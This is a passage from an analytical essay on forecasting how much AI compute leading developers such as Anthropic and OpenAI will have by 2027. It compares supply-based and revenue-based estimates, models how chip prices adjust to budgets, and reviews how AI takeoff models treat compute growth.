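If the world stock is 180 million H100e and revenue only triples, the disagreement reverses and the top-down estimate is the higher one. At a share of 15% to 20%, the leader would have 27 to 36 million H100e, but its revenue pays for only 15 million. The gap arises because the top-down method applies the same share to a larger stock, and the additional chips bring the developer no additional money. Renting that much compute at $12,000 per H100e per year would cost $324 billion to $432 billion a year, which would require revenue of $540 billion to $720 billion. Alternatively, the price would have to fall to between $5,000 and $6,700, well below anything in the 2026 market.

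With both the larger stock and tenfold revenue, the bottom-up result is again higher, by 14 to 23 million H100e. Revenue growth is still the main cause, but the developer would now need only 28% of the world's compute instead of half. That share is high but not absurd, since OpenAI and Anthropic together already used about 18% of running chips at the end of 2025.

In the middle case of 135 million H100e, the two methods disagree in the same way as at 180 million, but by less. A share of 15% to 20% would be 20 to 27 million H100e, which the developer could afford if its revenue grew 4 to 5.4 times. So if revenue triples and chip sales continue at their recent pace, Dean's share looks too high for a developer that spends only 60% of its revenue on compute.

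### OpenAI and Anthropic with their own figures

The calculation so far uses a starting revenue and a ratio that fit Anthropic. OpenAI has less revenue but spends much more on compute relative to that revenue, with investors covering the difference. The next table therefore shows the companies separately, using the same $12,000 price.

| End of 2027 | Run-rate revenue | Compute-to-revenue ratio | Compute spending per year | Compute |
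|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if revenue triples | $300 billion | 0.6 | $180 billion | 15M H100e |
| Anthropic, based on its own revenue projection | about $155 billion | 0.6 | $93 billion | 8M H100e |
| OpenAI, at its 2025 ratio | about $150 billion | 1.25 | $188 billion | 16M H100e |
| OpenAI, if spending only equals revenue | about $150 billion | 1.0 | $150 billion | 12.5M H100e |

The table's revenue figure for OpenAI is extrapolated from a FutureSearch estimate that the company's annual run rate will be $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI's managers have mentioned "$70 billion or more", but they may be counting the full value of sales through partners. FutureSearch expects growth of 20% to 25% a quarter in the first half of 2027. If that pace continued all year, the run rate would reach $135 billion to $160 billion.

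So OpenAI could have as much compute as Anthropic with half the revenue, as long as investors kept paying for the difference. At a ratio of 1.25, it would spend about $38 billion a year more on compute than it earned, before any other costs. The capacity plan implies similar spending. Dylan Patel puts a year's rent at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so 12 gigawatts would cost $120 billion to $180 billion a year.

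OpenAI's longer-term budget fits the plan less well. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows by the same percentage each year from $50 billion, OpenAI will spend about $82 billion on compute in 2027. Growing from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts that year means using about 8.3 gigawatts on average, which would cost $83 billion to $125 billion. To follow the plan within the $856 billion total, OpenAI would have to pay the lowest of these prices, add most of the capacity late in the year, or spend more in 2027 and let spending grow more slowly afterward.

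Anthropic's revenue projection gives the lowest result in the table. Parekh reports that the company expects revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Steady growth to that level from a run rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 would put the run rate at about $155 billion at the end of 2027. That gives a compute budget of $93 billion, just below the $95 billion to $143 billion a year that Measured AI's 9.5 gigawatts would cost at the same rents. If Anthropic adds that much capacity, it must either expect higher revenue than it has told investors or plan to raise its ratio of compute spending to revenue above 0.6.

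The first explanation seems more likely. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster in 2026 than the company projected. Its projection for 2028 may also be too low, and new data centers could help it earn more. Parekh describes a site in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable computing power, which could bring in $1.3 billion of revenue a month for about $200 million in chip rent. That assumes Anthropic would use all the chips to serve customers and find enough buyers at current prices. Neither is certain, and the company expected to spend more than twice as much in 2026 on training as on serving customers.

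## How to combine the two methods

A combined forecast has to account for who pays for the compute, which the top-down method omits, and whether enough of it exists, which the bottom-up method omits. It can do both by adjusting the chip price until all buyers' budgets together pay for exactly the chips that exist.

### Share of compute and share of spending

Suppose every user pays the same price, p, for an H100e-year. A developer with a budget of B dollars a year gets B / p. All users together get their total spending, T, divided by p, and this has to equal the world's stock, S. The price is therefore T / S. Dividing the developer's compute by the world's stock gives its share:

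**s = (B / p) / S = B / T**

A developer that accounts for 15% of the world's spending on compute uses 15% of the world's compute, because the price of a chip cancels out.

Suppose the world has 100 million H100e and users spend $1 trillion a year on them, so each costs $10,000 a year. Two developers each spend $150 billion and get 15 million H100e. Then both double their budgets while everyone else keeps spending the same amount.

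| | Before | After, if the price stayed fixed | After, if the price adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's budget | $150 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Everyone else's budget | $700 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| Price per H100e-year | $10,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Each developer's compute | 15M | 30M | 23M |
| Everyone else's compute | 70M | 70M | 54M |
| Total | 100M | 130M | 100M |

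Holding the price fixed gives an impossible result, because users would need 30 million more H100e than exist. If the price adjusts, each developer gets 54% more compute instead of 100% more.

The same reasoning applies to other budgets. If buyers with a joint share s multiply their budgets by k and nobody else changes theirs, their compute grows by a factor of k / (1 + s(k − 1)). A buyer with 1% of the world's compute that doubles its budget gets 1.98 times as much compute, so assuming a fixed price is accurate enough for a small company. When buyers with a joint share of 30% double their budgets, they get 1.54 times as much, and at 50% they get only 1.33 times as much.

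A developer's compute also depends on its rivals' budgets. If only one of the two developers doubled its budget, the price would rise to $11,500 per H100e. That developer would get 26 million H100e, and the other would get 13 million instead of 15 million for the same spending.

The weakest assumption here is that everyone else spends exactly $700 billion at any price. If these other users gave up no chips, the two developers would pay $20,000 per H100e for the 30 million they already had between them. If the other users would release as many chips as anyone wanted at $11,000 each, the price would rise no further and each developer would get 27 million.

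### Solving for the price

A forecaster can apply this to real companies in five steps:

1. Project the world's compute stock for the chosen date.
2. Build a compute budget for every large buyer, including the developer's rivals, and one for all the smaller buyers together.
3. Divide each budget by a trial price, convert the results to shares of the world's stock, and check whether the shares add up to 100%.
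4. If they don't, solve for the price at which they do. With a single price, this is total spending divided by the stock.
5. Revise the budgets and the supply in light of the new price, and repeat until the numbers stop changing much.

A reasonable estimate of the chip stock at the end of 2027 is 135 million H100e, assuming chip sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Anthropic's budget would be $180 billion a year if its revenue triples in 2027, and OpenAI's would be about $188 billion if its ratio of compute spending to revenue stays at the 2025 level.

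The hard part is estimating everyone else's budget. At the end of 2025, users other than these two had about 17 million H100e. At the $14,100 per H100e-year that OpenAI was then paying, renting those chips would have cost about $240 billion a year. This is probably too high, since it assumes every chip sold was already in use. The table gives rough calculations of what happens if that spending grows at different rates for two years.

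| Yearly growth in everyone else's spending | Everyone else's budget | Price per H100e-year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | $690 billion | $7,900 | 23M (17%) | 24M (18%) |
| 2× | $960 billion | $9,800 | 18M (14%) | 19M (14%) |
| 2.3× | $1,270 billion | $12,100 | 15M (11%) | 15M (11%) |

A bottom-up forecast at $12,000 per H100e-year therefore implicitly assumes that everyone else's spending grows about 2.3 times a year. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing only 1.7 times a year. This is a rough guide at best to everyone else's spending, because part of it pays for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but it suggests that the two developers might get a larger share than their budgets alone imply.

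The first row fails the fifth step, though. Chips and interest cost about $8,200 per H100e-year in Anthropic's Broadcom-backed lease, before buildings and power. Few companies would keep ordering chips if they expected to rent them out for $7,900, so the stock would be below 135 million. With a stock of 110 million and the same budgets, the price would be about $9,700 and each developer would have about 19 million H100e. Their shares would stay at 17% and 18%, because shares depend only on spending.

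The third step also catches the opposite error. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2027, its budget would be $600 billion, enough to buy 50 million H100e at $12,000 each. With OpenAI's budget and the highest figure for everyone else, total demand would be 171 million H100e, or 127% of the stock. The price would have to rise to about $15,200, at which Anthropic would get 39 million H100e and OpenAI would get 12 million instead of 16 million.

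### Contracts, different prices and private fleets

The compute market has no single price, and most of its chips are not for sale on any given day. These complications change the result by different amounts. The table starts from the earlier case, in which two developers double their budgets to $300 billion each and the world has 100 million H100e.

| Assumption | Price for chips on the market | Each developer's compute | Gain |
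|---|---|---|---|
| One price, fixed supply | $13,000 | 23.1M | 54% |
| Old contracts cover 80% of chips | $25,000 | 19.2M | 28% |
| Google and Meta keep 33M at any price | $14,500 | 20.7M | 38% |
| Supply rises by 10% | $11,800 | 25.4M | 69% |
| Supply rises by 30% | $10,000 | 30M | 100% |

Long contracts make the biggest difference in the short run. In the second row, every user has 80% of its chips under contract at the old price of $10,000. Each developer keeps 12 million H100e for $120 billion and has $180 billion left. Everyone else has $140 billion left, so buyers spend a total of $500 billion on the remaining 20 million H100e, and the open-market price rises to $25,000. Each developer can buy only 7.2 million H100e at that price, which brings the average price across all its chips to about $15,600.

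This probably overstates the effect. A company that rents chips for $10,000 could sublet them for $25,000 if its contract allows it, and many would. Contracts also expire, and users will have renegotiated most of today's within three or four years. The single-price result is therefore a poor guide to the next few months but a better one for three or four years ahead.

Different prices call for a correction to the formula. If a developer pays its own price, q, and the average user pays p, its share becomes:

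**s = (B / T) × (p / q)**

A developer that accounts for 10% of world spending and pays 30% less than average per unit of compute has about 14% of the compute. This matters for Anthropic, which rents many of the cheaper Google and Amazon chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and its cloud bill for the year was 42% as large. Part of that gap may arise because the compute is measured at year-end while the bill covers the whole year. A forecaster can estimate each developer's discount from past spending and assume that it lasts, but it could shrink if other companies start to compete for the same chips.

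The revenue method is harder to apply to Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute and pay for it mainly from advertising and other businesses. Their compute budgets therefore do not depend on how much their AI models earn, and they pay no rent on their own chips. Economists usually count the rent an owner gives up as a cost. If Google could rent out an H100e for $13,000 but uses it for search instead, that use costs Google $13,000.

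The formula then still works if the two companies respond to this cost. Google seems to, at least partly, since it rents many chips to Anthropic, which competes directly with Google's own AI lab, but Meta might not. If neither company gave up any chips, other buyers would have to compete for the remaining two-thirds, and each developer's gain would fall from 54% to 38%.

Finally, a high price encourages companies to make more chips. In the example, the world's stock would have to rise by 30% to bring the price back to $10,000, and each developer would then get the full 30 million H100e. So the fixed-price forecast is eventually right if suppliers can expand at constant cost, but they can't expand quickly. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in the scale of investment, up to four or five years for a new chip factory.

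### How revenue can grow faster than compute

Anthropic's revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year, while Dwarkesh Patel estimates that AI developers' compute grows about threefold a year. If both rates continued, each unit of compute would have to bring in about 3.3 times as much revenue as the year before. Patel argues that this can happen if developers' profit margins rise, compute becomes more expensive, or developers use a larger share of their compute to serve customers.

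These three follow from the definition of gross margin. A developer with C H100e at price p spends C × p on compute. If it uses a fraction i of this to serve customers, and m is its gross margin, counting compute as the only cost of serving them, then its revenue is:

**R = C × p × i / (1 − m)**

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 roughly fit. It spent $8.9 billion on compute, about a third of it on serving customers, and had $16.3 billion in revenue, which implies a margin of about 82%. The next table starts from these figures and a price of $12,500, and shows how much each quantity would have to change, with the others held fixed, for threefold growth in compute to produce tenfold growth in revenue.

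| | Starting value | Value needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 82% | 95% |
| Price per H100e-year | $12,500 | about $42,000 |
| Share of compute that serves customers | 33% | 110% |

The last of these is impossible. Patel points out that developers also want to avoid it most, because a company that stops investing in better models is close to being an ordinary cloud provider. Patel thinks the share has been rising anyway, and Epoch AI found that it rose at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025.

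More recently, however, the share of compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers fell from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, and projections for OpenAI's spending imply that its share will fall to 28% in 2026. If Anthropic's share rose to 43%, slightly above its 2025 level, its revenue would be multiplied by 1.3, which would help but be far from enough.

Higher margins explain most of what has happened so far. Anthropic's margin rose from about 40% in 2025 to about 82% in the first half of 2026, as its revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers more than tripled.

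Another such increase in revenue per dollar would raise the margin to about 95%. Patel finds this hard to believe because a developer's margin depends on how much better its models are than the next best alternative. Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that competition already limits what it can charge.

That leaves more expensive compute, which Patel expects to account for much of the difference. Rental prices rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 in the year to October 2026, far less than the factor of 3.3 that would be needed if nothing else changed. Some evidence suggests that the upward pressure on prices will continue. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce by modeling Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of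 2025. It calibrated the estimate against 111 real tests.

The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it replies:

| Length of each request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second at current prices. It found that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. For short requests, even the highest estimate of demand was a fifth of supply, but at these growth rates demand would catch up in about a year and a half. For the longest requests, which are typical of AI agents, supply may already have been too small.

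This is stronger evidence that Patel is right about the direction of the change than about its size. Token counts are a weak measure of demand for compute because they combine tokens from large and small models, and much of the growth could come from cheap models. Epoch AI also expects everyday users to move to smaller models as access to the best ones becomes more expensive, which would hold down the price of compute.

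Patel also argues that higher compute prices and higher margins could go together. Suppose the best model finishes a job in one H100-hour and a weaker model needs two. The best model's developer can then charge up to $2 extra for the job if an H100-hour costs $2, and up to $20 extra if it costs $20. Expensive compute would therefore favor the developers with the most efficient models and make it harder for new companies to catch up.

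Tenfold growth in revenue would probably need all three changes. If the share of compute for customers rose from 33% to 43% and the price of compute rose by a factor of 1.4, the margin would still have to reach 90%. If developers quadrupled their compute instead of tripling it, a margin of 87% would be enough. Either could happen in a single year, but repeating it the year after would be much harder.

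A forecaster using the bottom-up method therefore cannot raise revenue growth without changing the other inputs. If we ignore outside finance, the compute-to-revenue ratio equals (1 − m) / i. It was about 0.55 for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and would be 0.23 in the case with a 90% margin. If revenue grows tenfold, the ratio falls to 0.23 and the price of compute rises to 1.4 times its old level, compute grows threefold. A forecast that kept the old ratio and price would show tenfold growth, which is more than three times too high.

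### Feedback from better AI

Better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and more compute helps developers build better AI. Neither method handles this loop well.

A fixed supply forecast mostly leaves out the effect of AI progress on chip supply. Dean allows for AI helping to design more efficient chips in 2027, but otherwise the world's stock follows a set path. If AI improved twice as fast as Dean expected and revenue rose with it, the forecast for the world's stock at the end of 2027 would still be 100 million H100e.

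A revenue forecast includes the loop but can project growth past any physical limit. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project simply extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and multiplying by 4.1 each year. The projection reached $100 trillion, close to the size of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight as evidence about when AI could do most work, but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

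The $100 trillion figure would fail badly as a compute forecast. If the companies spent 60% of it on compute at $12,000 per H100e-year, they would be paying for 5 billion H100e. Europe 2031 projects that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, which would be roughly 670 million H100e at the efficiency Dean forecast for 2027. Chips will improve after 2027, but they would have to become more than seven times as efficient in four years, even if these companies used all of the world's AI compute.

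### How takeoff models set compute growth

Anyone modeling AI takeoff has to choose between these problems. In the AI Futures Model, users enter a path for the leading developer's compute, and nothing in the simulation changes it. The August 2026 version can use revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding, but this revenue does not pay for any chips.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, does the same with fewer parameters. METR is a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. In its model, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. Growth then slows gradually from a factor of 2 a year in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, which approximates the AI Futures Model's path after 2030. METR notes that neither model includes how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

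*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses a bottom-up input, OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 followed by the company's own projections. This is closer to a real budget, but the path is just as fixed, so the forecast's compute would not change if AI sold better than OpenAI expected.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates compute growth rather than assuming it. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output among consumption, compute, research and other investment so as to maximize the value of consumption over time. More compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest in compute.

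Three things slow this loop down. Chips lose about 30% of their value to the stock each year through failures and obsolescence. Waste heat sets a distant upper limit on the total. Most importantly, compute costs more to add when the planner adds it quickly. If x is the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost of adding it is proportional to:

**((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)**

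Here a sets how strongly the speed of adding compute affects its cost, and χ sets how steeply the cost rises with speed. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. Suppose a is 1 and χ is 3. Adding compute equal to the existing stock in a year then costs 2.3 times what it would without this friction. Adding twice that amount costs 4.3 times the frictionless price per unit, so doubling the addition multiplies the total cost by 3.7.

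This treats supply more realistically than assuming a constant price does. The 30% loss also matters more in later years. When the stock grows by only 25% a year, chip makers have to produce the equivalent of about 55% of the existing stock each year, 30% to replace lost capacity and 25% for growth.

But the amount the planner invests is not believable. The model's result is that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI right away, about 25 times what companies were on course to spend in 2026. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. Real investors don't know what returns they will get, so they build in stages and check the results before spending more. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends using the model to study general patterns and calls its numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The model also has no competing developers, so it cannot be used to estimate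 any one company's share.

Which simplification causes more error depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If AI improved dramatically in early 2027, the chips available that year would come mostly from factories and orders that already existed. More revenue would raise the price and move chips between users, but it would add few chips to the supply. If the two developers in the earlier example tripled their budgets to $450 billion each, the price would rise to $16,000 per H100e, and each would get 28 million H100e instead of 15 million, while the total supply stayed at 100 million.

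A fixed path is therefore reasonable for the world's stock during a takeoff of about a year, but not for the leading developer's share, which could nearly double. In a takeoff of three years or more, new factories could open and AI might speed up their construction, so the world's stock should respond as well. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make this correction by judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, above the model's 43%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

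### One year ahead and several years ahead

When the first pass through the five steps gives inconsistent results, a forecaster has to decide which inputs to change. For a date one year away, the developer's budget deserves more trust, because the developer has already signed contracts for much of the compute it will use. Anthropic, for example, has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, well above its current rate of spending. Contracts also fix much of the price, so a jump in rents affects only the compute the developer has yet to buy.

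The world's stock of AI chips is also fairly predictable a year ahead, but the top-down method still needs an estimate of the developer's share, and the best evidence for next year's share is the developer's own contracts. Over that period, supply forecasts are most useful for checking whether suppliers can deliver what the developer has contracted for. Estimates based on spending have also worked fairly well for the recent past, since Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute from spending and from electrical power nearly matched for 2025, though not for 2024.

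Over longer horizons, errors in revenue growth compound much faster than errors in supply growth. Suppose a developer's revenue could grow anywhere from 2 to 4.6 times a year. After three years it would be 8 to 97 times as large, a twelvefold range. If the world's compute grows 1.7 to 2.6 times a year, it would be 5 to 18 times as large, a range of less than fourfold. The developer's share of that compute is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and errors in supply and share are independent, the combined range is six- to sevenfold. That is about half as wide as the revenue range, which doesn't yet include errors in the price of compute.

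The supply method deserves more weight in forecasts about three or more years ahead. It deserves still more if the leading developers use up most of their room to take a larger share of chip supply, because larger budgets then mainly raise chip prices.

The best way to choose the share in such a forecast is still to compare the company's budget with other buyers' budgets. If demand for AI turns out twice as high as expected and every buyer's budget doubles, the shares stay the same and only the price forecast is wrong. But a mistake about one company's budget does change its share. FutureSearch's forecast of OpenAI's mid-2027 revenue, for example, more than doubled between June and November 2026. If OpenAI's compute budget had started at 10% of world spending and risen in proportion, while other buyers' budgets stayed the same, its share would have risen to 20%.
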